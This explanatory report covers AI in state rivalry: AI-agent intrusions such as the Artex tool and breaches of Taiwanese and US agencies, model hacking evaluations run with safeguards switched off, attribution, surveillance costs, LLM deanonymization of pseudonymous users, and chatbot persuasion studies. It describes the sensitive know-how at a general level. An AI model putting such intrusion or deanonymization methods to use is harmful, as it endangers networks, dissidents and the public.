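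Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the intrusion and said the agencies had repaired the damage. It described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, a more modest claim than "fully autonomous". SecureWorld quotes Diana Kelley of the security firm Noma, who thought people had chosen the initial targets and objectives.

Nobody has confirmed who the attackers were. The ministry said only that the operation came from overseas. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, reports that the tool's internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Only the internal messages are evidence of who the attackers were, since the stolen data came from the victim, and the attackers could have chosen Simplified Chinese to mislead. According to Lee, Dream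 also could not tell which AI model the agents used.

The attackers had built their system from two agent programs that anyone can download. State hackers are increasingly using free language models too. In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the groups used DeepSeek and other open-source models. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

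TeamT5's figure compares the same groups before and after they adopted AI, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of larger budgets or new orders. The researchers also could not always identify which model the groups used, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. Martin (2026) wrote in mid-September, in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in cyberattacks worldwide.

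### Artex and the American agencies

A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defenders to test their own systems. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to a language model and sets a goal, and its agents then attempt the intrusion. Hackers began misusing it within weeks. The FBI said in a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, meaning an administrator's level of control. The FBI also warned that Artex let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. In one campaign, criminals stole about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions.

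Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the engineer has denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. He withdrew the code in October, but copies had already spread. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and to companies testing their own defences.

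State groups adopted Artex as well. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon and two from North Korea.

On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were probably behind several breaches of American government networks. The officials it quoted were more certain about some breaches than others. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that they were "quite confident" about the breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse publicly available information. Officials and outside experts thought that China-linked hackers had "likely" used the AI tool Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a national database for police. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach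 CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that some of them gave a similar assessment of an attack that disrupted the Agriculture Department's systems for paying farmers.

How much the hackers took is unclear. The officials spoke anonymously, and the published reports lack the evidence outsiders would need to check their conclusion. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies such allegations. The use of Artex in all three attacks is weak evidence of Chinese involvement, since North Korean groups and ordinary criminals use the same tool, though the New York Post treated it as a major sign.

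The next day, the FBI issued a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which names no culprits. (The FBI now writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, and does not mean AI beyond human ability.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but neither agency has published a count. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting Artex to a series of outages that hit American banks, airports and Microsoft services in November.

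### Russia, North Korea and Iran

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found that attacks on the country's security and defence sector had used malicious software that relied on a language model to generate commands once it was inside a system. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the attacks were attributed to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. AI played a smaller role here than in the Taiwan case, because the model supplied one component of the attack and did not run the operation.

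North Korea's use of AI is better documented. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) ranks eight of the country's hacking groups by how far they have adopted it. Three use AI throughout their work, four are adopting it quickly and one is at an earlier stage. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes some of the results. One group posed as recruiters for three fake companies within a week in June. Another produced more than 100 bait documents in August and September, each with details specific to its target, and made dozens of them within minutes. Microsoft judges that people still direct these operations. The ranking does not measure how much more the groups steal because of AI.

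Iranian state hackers have used language models to write and translate deceptive emails and to research foreign experts and defence organisations. There is less evidence that they use AI in the intrusions themselves. In August 2026, after cyberattacks on American water systems, the US Treasury sanctioned six hackers who worked for Iran's intelligence ministry. Uren describes the case without mentioning any use of AI.

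### American and allied programmes

There is no comparable public account of an American intrusion run by AI agents, but this is weak evidence that none has taken place. Most of the reports above come from American companies and agencies or from firms in Israel and Taiwan, which have little reason to expose operations by their own governments or those governments' allies. A Chinese company that detected an American operation might also prefer to tell only the Chinese government.

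US Cyber Command openly conducts offensive cyber operations, and Britain has acknowledged that its National Cyber Force does too. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Cyber Command had given Twenty, an American start-up that builds AI for offensive hacking, a contract worth up to $12.6 million. The contract shows that Cyber Command wants to be able to hack with AI, but doesn't prove that it has done so.

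In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. Outsiders cannot fully check this accusation, as is the case with many accusations against China.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

The offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending, depends partly on what the best models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute measures this by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, without help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6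 Sol had never succeeded.

The designers of the hardest network had secured it properly and not planted a way in. But nobody was defending it during the tests, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is alarming for organisations with no one watching their networks at night, but it is weaker evidence about the risk to those with an alert security team.

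Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software through Project Glasswing. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A clear gain in finding flaws would have helped defenders more, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it, while attackers can exploit flaws that others have already published.

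A head start for defenders lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model. Moonshot tried to limit this danger by removing material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone has been able to download since November 4. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the removal had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The lower score is still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. A government with skilled engineers could train the model further and restore some of what Moonshot took out.

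Speed is the clearest advantage AI gives attackers, but it makes them easier to detect. Constantin quotes Joe Lin, the chief executive of Twenty, as saying of Artex, "You can move very, very fast, but you're trading off on stealth." Artex does not hide its activity by default, and Microsoft advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of varied requests from a single source. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A thief who copies a database in three hours may not care about being noticed an hour later, but a state that wants to remain inside a power grid until a war begins has to stay hidden. None of the cases above shows an AI agent doing so for months.

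Careful spies can also use AI to build their tools. The security firm Bitdefender has studied a group it calls SilkParasite, which targets governments in Central Asia. Bitdefender links the group to China with medium confidence. The group appears to use AI to write and test its spying software, while people run the operations quietly. Uren calls this the first compelling evidence that a competent espionage group has made AI part of its normal work. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes another China-aligned group that used AI to improve a publicly available attack tool. Defenders can see little sign of this use of AI because it happens before the intrusion starts.

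Trey Ford of the security firm Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that AI had made a capable intrusion far cheaper, "while the cost of defending an enterprise hasn't moved at all". An attacker needs only one way in and loses little when an attempt fails, while a defender has to find every exposed system, test each fix and sometimes interrupt a service to install it.

But the agents in Taiwan used familiar weaknesses that the agencies could have fixed, and Artex typically attacks flaws that already have a patch. Kelley argues that good control over accounts and logins can stop such attacks, and a defender can run the same kind of agent on its own network first. Uren mentions a recent exercise in which an American water organisation detected and responded to a simulated intrusion by CISA's testers.

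AI now favours fast attackers over organisations that take weeks to install security updates. The advantage is smaller against organisations that update quickly and monitor their networks, and it could reverse if defenders keep getting the best models first. Many of the most attractive targets are slow to update. Government agencies and utilities often run old systems, and CISA, the US agency that is supposed to help them, has lost staff to job cuts and has not had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years.

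### Who did it?

To establish who carried out an attack, which is called attribution, investigators usually combine evidence such as the servers the attacker rents, habits in the code and the choice of victims. When hackers use a model that runs on a company's servers, the company may also have records of that use. Anthropic could link accounts, reconstruct what the hackers asked for and ban them. Lee argues that attacks run on Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers do not report criminal use. If the attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, no company has records of the use.

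AI also removes some of the older clues investigators use to group attacks together, such as signs that the same programmers wrote the software. SilkParasite had seven families of remote-control software in several programming languages. Bitdefender suspects that AI produced two of them from a single design, though it says their similarity is not conclusive. A group that can rewrite its tools with little effort can also replace them soon after a security firm exposes them. Widely shared tools cause the opposite problem, as with Artex, because they make attacks by many unrelated groups look alike.

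Groups that use AI agents still leave some evidence, because they have to rent servers, hire people and report to someone. American investigators identified QTFY's company, several of its business partners and the parts of China from which officials had used its network, and the Justice Department seized its internet domains in August 2026.

The difficulty of identifying hackers matters most in a crisis. If a country finds an intruder in its electricity grid during a dispute with a rival, it might not be able to tell whether the intruder plans to spy or to sabotage the grid until the intruder acts. If it also can't tell whether the intruder is its rival, a third state or a criminal, it may retaliate against the wrong country, or do nothing and invite more attacks. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* warns that blaming the wrong attacker could escalate a conflict,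 and that the speed of attacks creates pressure to let machines respond automatically. An automatic response would leave no time to find out who was responsible.

Doubt about who carried out an attack can also restrain a government, since leaders are reluctant to start a conflict on evidence they might have to withdraw. But it makes deterrence harder, because a state that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. Hidden cheating undermines pacing in a similar way in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

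### How each side sees the other's tools

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, Chen warned that some countries could now find large numbers of flaws and carry out complex attacks automatically, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin reports that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss China's own hacking, although American agencies had tied QTFY to units of his ministry the month before.

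In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had given a similar warning that frontier models could reshape both attack and defence within months. Each side was worried about what the other's technology could do, regardless of what its developers intended.

Anthropic presents Mythos Preview as a way to fix flaws in software, and the fixes would also protect Chinese users of the same software. But the Chinese government cannot check whether American intelligence agencies learn of a flaw before it is fixed. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying.

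The US government has similar reasons for suspicion. According to the FBI and its partners, as of September 2021 a Chinese government testing centre was passing security flaws to the Ministry of State Security for review before publishing them. Artex also began as a defensive tool, but American officials now associate it mainly with Chinese attacks, which shows that a security dilemma can develop here even if neither side starts in bad faith.

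### A head start in codebreaking

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and have not published their methods or named the affected algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

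Three days before the announcement, the NSA called the findings a "significant threat" to encryption and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance.

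The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and early knowledge of such a weakness could help it do both. It can move American secrets to safer systems before a rival knows to do the same. If the weakness is practical to exploit, it can also read foreign messages that still rely on the old algorithms, including messages it recorded years ago but could not decrypt. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this with the new findings, and its public advice has been entirely defensive. But China cannot confirm that the NSA hasn't done so, and has good reason to assume it has.

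Similar secrets have lasted for many years. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM cryptographers who designed the American encryption standard of the 1970s, revealed in 1994 that his team had known by 1974 of a powerful method for breaking ciphers. IBM used it to strengthen the standard and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academic researchers did not publish the method until about 1990.

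A sixteen-year lead is unlikely now. Two companies found the new weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory could find them too. Every rival also knows from the announcement that there is something to look for. If Chinese laboratories are as close behind in mathematics as they are in general ability, the United States may have only months to exploit the discovery alone. A large government usually takes years to switch its systems to new encryption.

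## How does AI change what a government can watch?

A government that taps a cable or puts cameras over a street still has to make sense of what it collects, which for a long time was the harder part. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informants for a population of 16 million. The internet and mobile phones have since produced far more material than any such force could read. AI makes it much cheaper to read this material, link it to particular people and flag what matters to the authorities.

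Governments can use several kinds of AI for surveillance. Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. Gait recognition does the same with the way a person walks. In 2018 the Chinese company Watrix said its version worked from 50 metres away, even on people who had covered their faces. Predictive policing software scores people or places by how closely they resemble past cases. Language models can censor or summarise messages and identify which records refer to the same person.

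### What it costs to read a million messages

Suppose a government wants to check one million short messages for signs of a planned protest, and a person takes 10 seconds per message and works 170 hours a month. These figures are illustrative. In 100 Chinese advertisements for jobs reviewing online content, the most common salary was about $420 to $840 a month, according to *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

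For each message, the language model reads 200 tokens (fragments of words), including its instructions, and writes 10. The price is Google's 2025 rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model: $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written.

| Who reads the messages | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts at $50 an hour | 2,778 hours | $139,000 |
| Chinese content reviewers | 2,778 hours | $6,900–13,700 |
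| Language model alone | 210 million tokens | $24 |
| Language model, with reviewers checking what it flags | 210 million tokens and 28 hours | $93–162 |

Even at ten times that price, the model alone would cost only $240. The table leaves out the cost of collecting the messages, which the government has to pay in any case.

The last row assumes that 100 of the million messages concern a protest, and that the model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers then receive 10,089 messages, 99 percent of which have nothing to do with a protest. Checking them all takes 28 hours. A government that skips this review saves little money and may send police to the homes of thousands of people who wrote nothing about a protest.

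### Identifying anonymous writers

Many people who criticise a government online rely on a pseudonym. A skilled investigator could often identify them from details they let slip, such as a city, a job or a hobby, but this used to take hours for each person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do it instead.

Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. In nearly all the other cases it declined to answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

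The researchers also tested the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They judged that the agent correctly identified nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and misidentified two, though nobody could fully verify those matches.

To work on a larger scale, the team built a system that matches two sets of profiles in four steps:

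1. A language model extracts revealing details from each person's posts.
2. Software converts these details into lists of numbers and finds the most similar profiles in the other set.
3. A stronger model compares the likeliest candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system estimates its confidence in each match, so that its user can discard the doubtful ones.

The table shows how many people the system found when the researchers set it strictly enough for 99 percent of its matches to be right. Researchers devised the older method in the 2000s to identify Netflix users from their film ratings.

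| Task | Candidates | Found with language models | Found with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 10,000 | About a third | Almost none |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments in different forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | None |

The film task was hard because the system could use only opinions about films, and almost half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. People who wrote more were much easier to find. When the researchers accepted 90 percent accuracy, the system found 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

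These success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to stay anonymous, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the share of wrong matches should carry over to real cases. Even if 90 percent of matches were correct, a police force that used the system to name 1,000 anonymous critics would accuse 100 people who had not written the posts.

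### China

China has the most extensive surveillance of any large country, and much of it predates language models. Skynet, a national camera network, dates from 2011. In 2022, police traced and visited some protesters against Covid-19 lockdowns who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Ryan and colleagues describe how officials are now trying to combine this surveillance data. The Pudong district of Shanghai has a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from rubbish violations to emergency calls, and was reportedly connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. One town in the district ordered software to raise an alarm when crowds gathered. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that its own City Brain had begun using DeepSeek's R1 model to process data.

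Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai also use AI, the "206 System", to help decide whether to arrest or release a suspect. Two academics with access to the system found that it used more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants the system's recommendation but not the data or method behind it. In Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, an earlier predictive system wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

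AI screens most of the content in online censorship, and people deal with what it misclassifies. Baidu and Tencent sell moderation software to smaller companies, which Chinese law requires to censor their users. Employers still advertise for reviewers with "political acumen" because software handles satire and coded language poorly. It has also performed poorly in Uyghur and Tibetan, which have too few speakers to attract commercial developers. The state is therefore paying for models in these languages. A government-funded laboratory in Beijing says it wants to use them to monitor public opinion in China's minority regions and in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

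Much of this evidence comes from procurement notices, state media and police announcements, which show what officials want more reliably than they show what works. Ryan and colleagues warn that both agencies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate.

American AI companies have seen some of this demand directly. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the company banned a user who wanted help planning a "probe" to scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would check travel bookings against police records and warn when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people were travelling. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used either system, and it describes the activity as the work of individuals, not the adoption of ChatGPT by a whole agency. In OpenAI's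 *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), users who wrote in the vocabulary of China's police asked for the design of a system to automatically collect posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing data.

### The United States and Russia

Some of the best-documented examples come from US immigration enforcement. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track each case. ICE agents also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government databases. The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and later reported an official's testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same woman, both wrong. One case can't establish how often the app is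 wrong, but it shows the danger of treating a match as proof of someone's immigration status.

American agencies also buy data that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Some agencies have interpreted the ruling as not covering location data that brokers gather from apps and advertising and sell openly. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned in 2022 that commercial data now included sensitive information on nearly everyone, and that buyers could often identify the people in supposedly anonymous records. It recommended that the intelligence agencies catalogue what they were buying.

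In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken the department's privacy rules when they bought and used phone location data. In 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE was buying a tool that tracked hundreds of millions of phones. AI makes this data more useful because it can link a phone that spends every night at one address to a name in another database and a face in a third. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about the possible use of AI in this way on Americans.

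The evidence for these American cases comes from contracts, testimony and an official audit, which is stronger evidence than a supplier's brochure. The cases do not show that American surveillance is as extensive as China's or serves the same purpose. But people the software misidentifies may have little chance to challenge the result in either country.

In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's use of facial recognition against Nikolay Glukhin had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a Russian court fined him. Police did not mention facial recognition in their files, but the European judges inferred its use from how quickly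 the police had found him and from the Russian government's failure to deny it.

### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and two other economists (2023) looked for a measurable effect in China. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 and compared them with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between police or other security agencies and makers of facial recognition software.

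When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both increases. The economists therefore also predicted unrest from local weather on days when protests were happening elsewhere in China, because a storm can keep people off the streets but is unlikely to change a police budget in other ways. With this method, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

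The economists then tested whether the software reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison between prefectures, so the economists examined how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. The increase was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where police had bought both software and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which fits the idea that collecting pictures is of limited use without an efficient way to go through them.

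Facial recognition bought by other government bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, so a general liking for new technology probably does not explain the result. But police forces that buy more software may differ from others in ways the study did not measure. The estimate is also fairly imprecise, and with some sets of controls it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The study cannot distinguish people who no longer had a grievance from people who had become afraid to show it.

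The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent. Many were for shops and other commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that one reason is access to government data, such as street video, which a company can use to train products for other buyers. They use the term "AI-tocracy" for this cycle, in which AI strengthens an authoritarian government, whose spending then improves the AI. They do not claim that China's stability or its success in AI depends mainly on this cycle.

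### Selling surveillance abroad

A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or about 15 percent of the total. The United States made 215.

China differs more in whom it sells to. The economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to account for some countries trading more with China in general. By this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to buy China's surveillance AI. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their purchases tended to coincide with their elections becoming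 less fair. Strong democracies did not show this pattern.

The timing suggests that some governments buy the technology to control protest. It does not show that the technology made elections less fair, since a ruler who is tightening control may buy it and undermine elections at the same time. The list of deals relies heavily on company announcements and news reports, and American companies may be less willing to publicise sales to dictators. The main results held, however, when the economists left out the United States. They knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals, so the number of deals is a poor guide to the value of each country's sales.

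### Watching journalists and exiles

Governments also watch critics who have moved abroad. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found evidence of Pegasus spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, and linked the operation to Saudi Arabia. Spyware like Pegasus, which is made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy years of messages, and a language model can now search them for names and plans.

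AI may also help with hacking. After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation in 2025 into Beijing's pursuit of dissidents overseas, hackers sent its reporters emails from invented Chinese whistleblowers. They also posed as ICIJ journalists. Their targets included Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists abroad. Citizen Lab found mistakes in the emails that suggested the hackers had used AI to choose targets and write messages with little supervision. Careless people could have made similar mistakes, so this isn't proof that the hackers used AI.

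The evidence of Chinese state involvement is stronger. Taiwanese investigators concluded that two executives of a local company had leased messaging accounts for about $161 each to a Chinese firm allegedly linked to state hackers. The executives received deferred prosecution orders, which conditionally suspend a case, so no trial has tested the evidence.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help editing reports on "cyber special operations" against critics. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a system that combined online manipulation with offline coercion, inside China and abroad. Taiwan News reports that it involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so the operation still relied heavily on people. The details come largely from one user's progress reports, which may be exaggerated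 because officials have a reason to make their work sound impressive.

### Is rivalry the reason?

Governments aim most of the surveillance described here at people inside their own borders. It is a poor fit for the term "arms race" if that means building something mainly because a rival has it. Chinese police bought facial recognition after local protests. European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that a November 2025 study session of China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, covered the use of AI to govern the internet and was about the "Internet ecosystem" at home. ICE uses its tools to find immigrants, and would have the same reason to do so if China had no AI industry.

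However, the study of Chinese police purchases cannot rule out a role for rivalry. It compares prefectures with each other in the same quarter, so it would miss anything that raised purchases nationwide, including tension with the United States. Governments can also use rivalry to justify systems that they later use on their own people. Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI then searched the results for information about Americans.

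There is better evidence that surveillance contributes to rivalry than the reverse. Chinese police contracts gave companies money and data that helped them develop commercial products and compete abroad. A government that wants to lead in AI therefore has an economic as well as a political reason to keep buying surveillance. An agreement to slow down frontier AI would remove neither reason, and a police force can already read a million messages with a cheap model from 2025.

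## Does AI make propaganda and manipulation more effective?

A cheap language model can read a million messages for $24 and write a million short comments for less than $50. Governments use such models in influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to change what a population believes or does. Whether AI makes these operations more effective depends on how much they can produce, how persuasive their messages are, and how many people read them. AI has made production far cheaper, and in experiments it persuades people well. But most operations that investigators have exposed reached small audiences, and DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

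### Producing more propaganda

*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., PNAS Nexus, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian-linked campaign. In September 2023 the site began using OpenAI's technology to rewrite other outlets' articles. Its output more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. These results don't show whether more people visited the site.

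Influence operators also use AI for coding and research. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) reports that a Chinese network, Spamouflage, used OpenAI's models to debug code and research the media as well as to write posts in four languages. In January 2025 Google described similar uses of its Gemini models. Iranian groups were responsible for about three-quarters of the activity. Google saw gains in productivity but no new kinds of operation.

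### How persuasive is a chatbot?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 language models, which argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average set-up they moved opinion by 9.4 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

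The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of 12 possible replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
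| Using a later version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.5 |

Tailoring messages to each person added little, although many people fear that AI will manipulate voters individually. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from tailoring in the United States either, and no clear gain from conversation over a generic message. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Their result is more reliable because their sample was much larger.

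Training and instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Picking the best reply raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download that Llama model, so a government can run a persuasive chatbot without a frontier model or an American company's permission.

The most persuasive models filled their replies with claims, and more of those claims were wrong. In the researchers' checks, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16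 percent on average. Lying did not seem to help by itself, since telling a model to invent evidence produced more false claims but no measurable gain in persuasion.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. A pro-Harris conversation raised the share of Americans who said they would vote for Kamala Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with a pro-Trump one, and a pro-Trump conversation raised Donald Trump's share by 2.2 points compared with a pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland the effects were between 6 and 10 points. When measured against people's own answers before the conversation, the American gains were smaller, at 2.1 points for Harris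 and 1.4 for Trump.

In this study too, the model was less persuasive when the researchers told it to avoid facts. Its effect on the vote for the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. About a third of the overall effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

Studies from 2026 strengthen the case that chatbots are persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that frontier models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than a group of human experts that included top performers from a persuasion tournament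 and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that AI can influence what people do as well as their opinions.

### What happens outside a survey?

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with an AI. Participants in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also question whether people would choose to have such long, demanding conversations.

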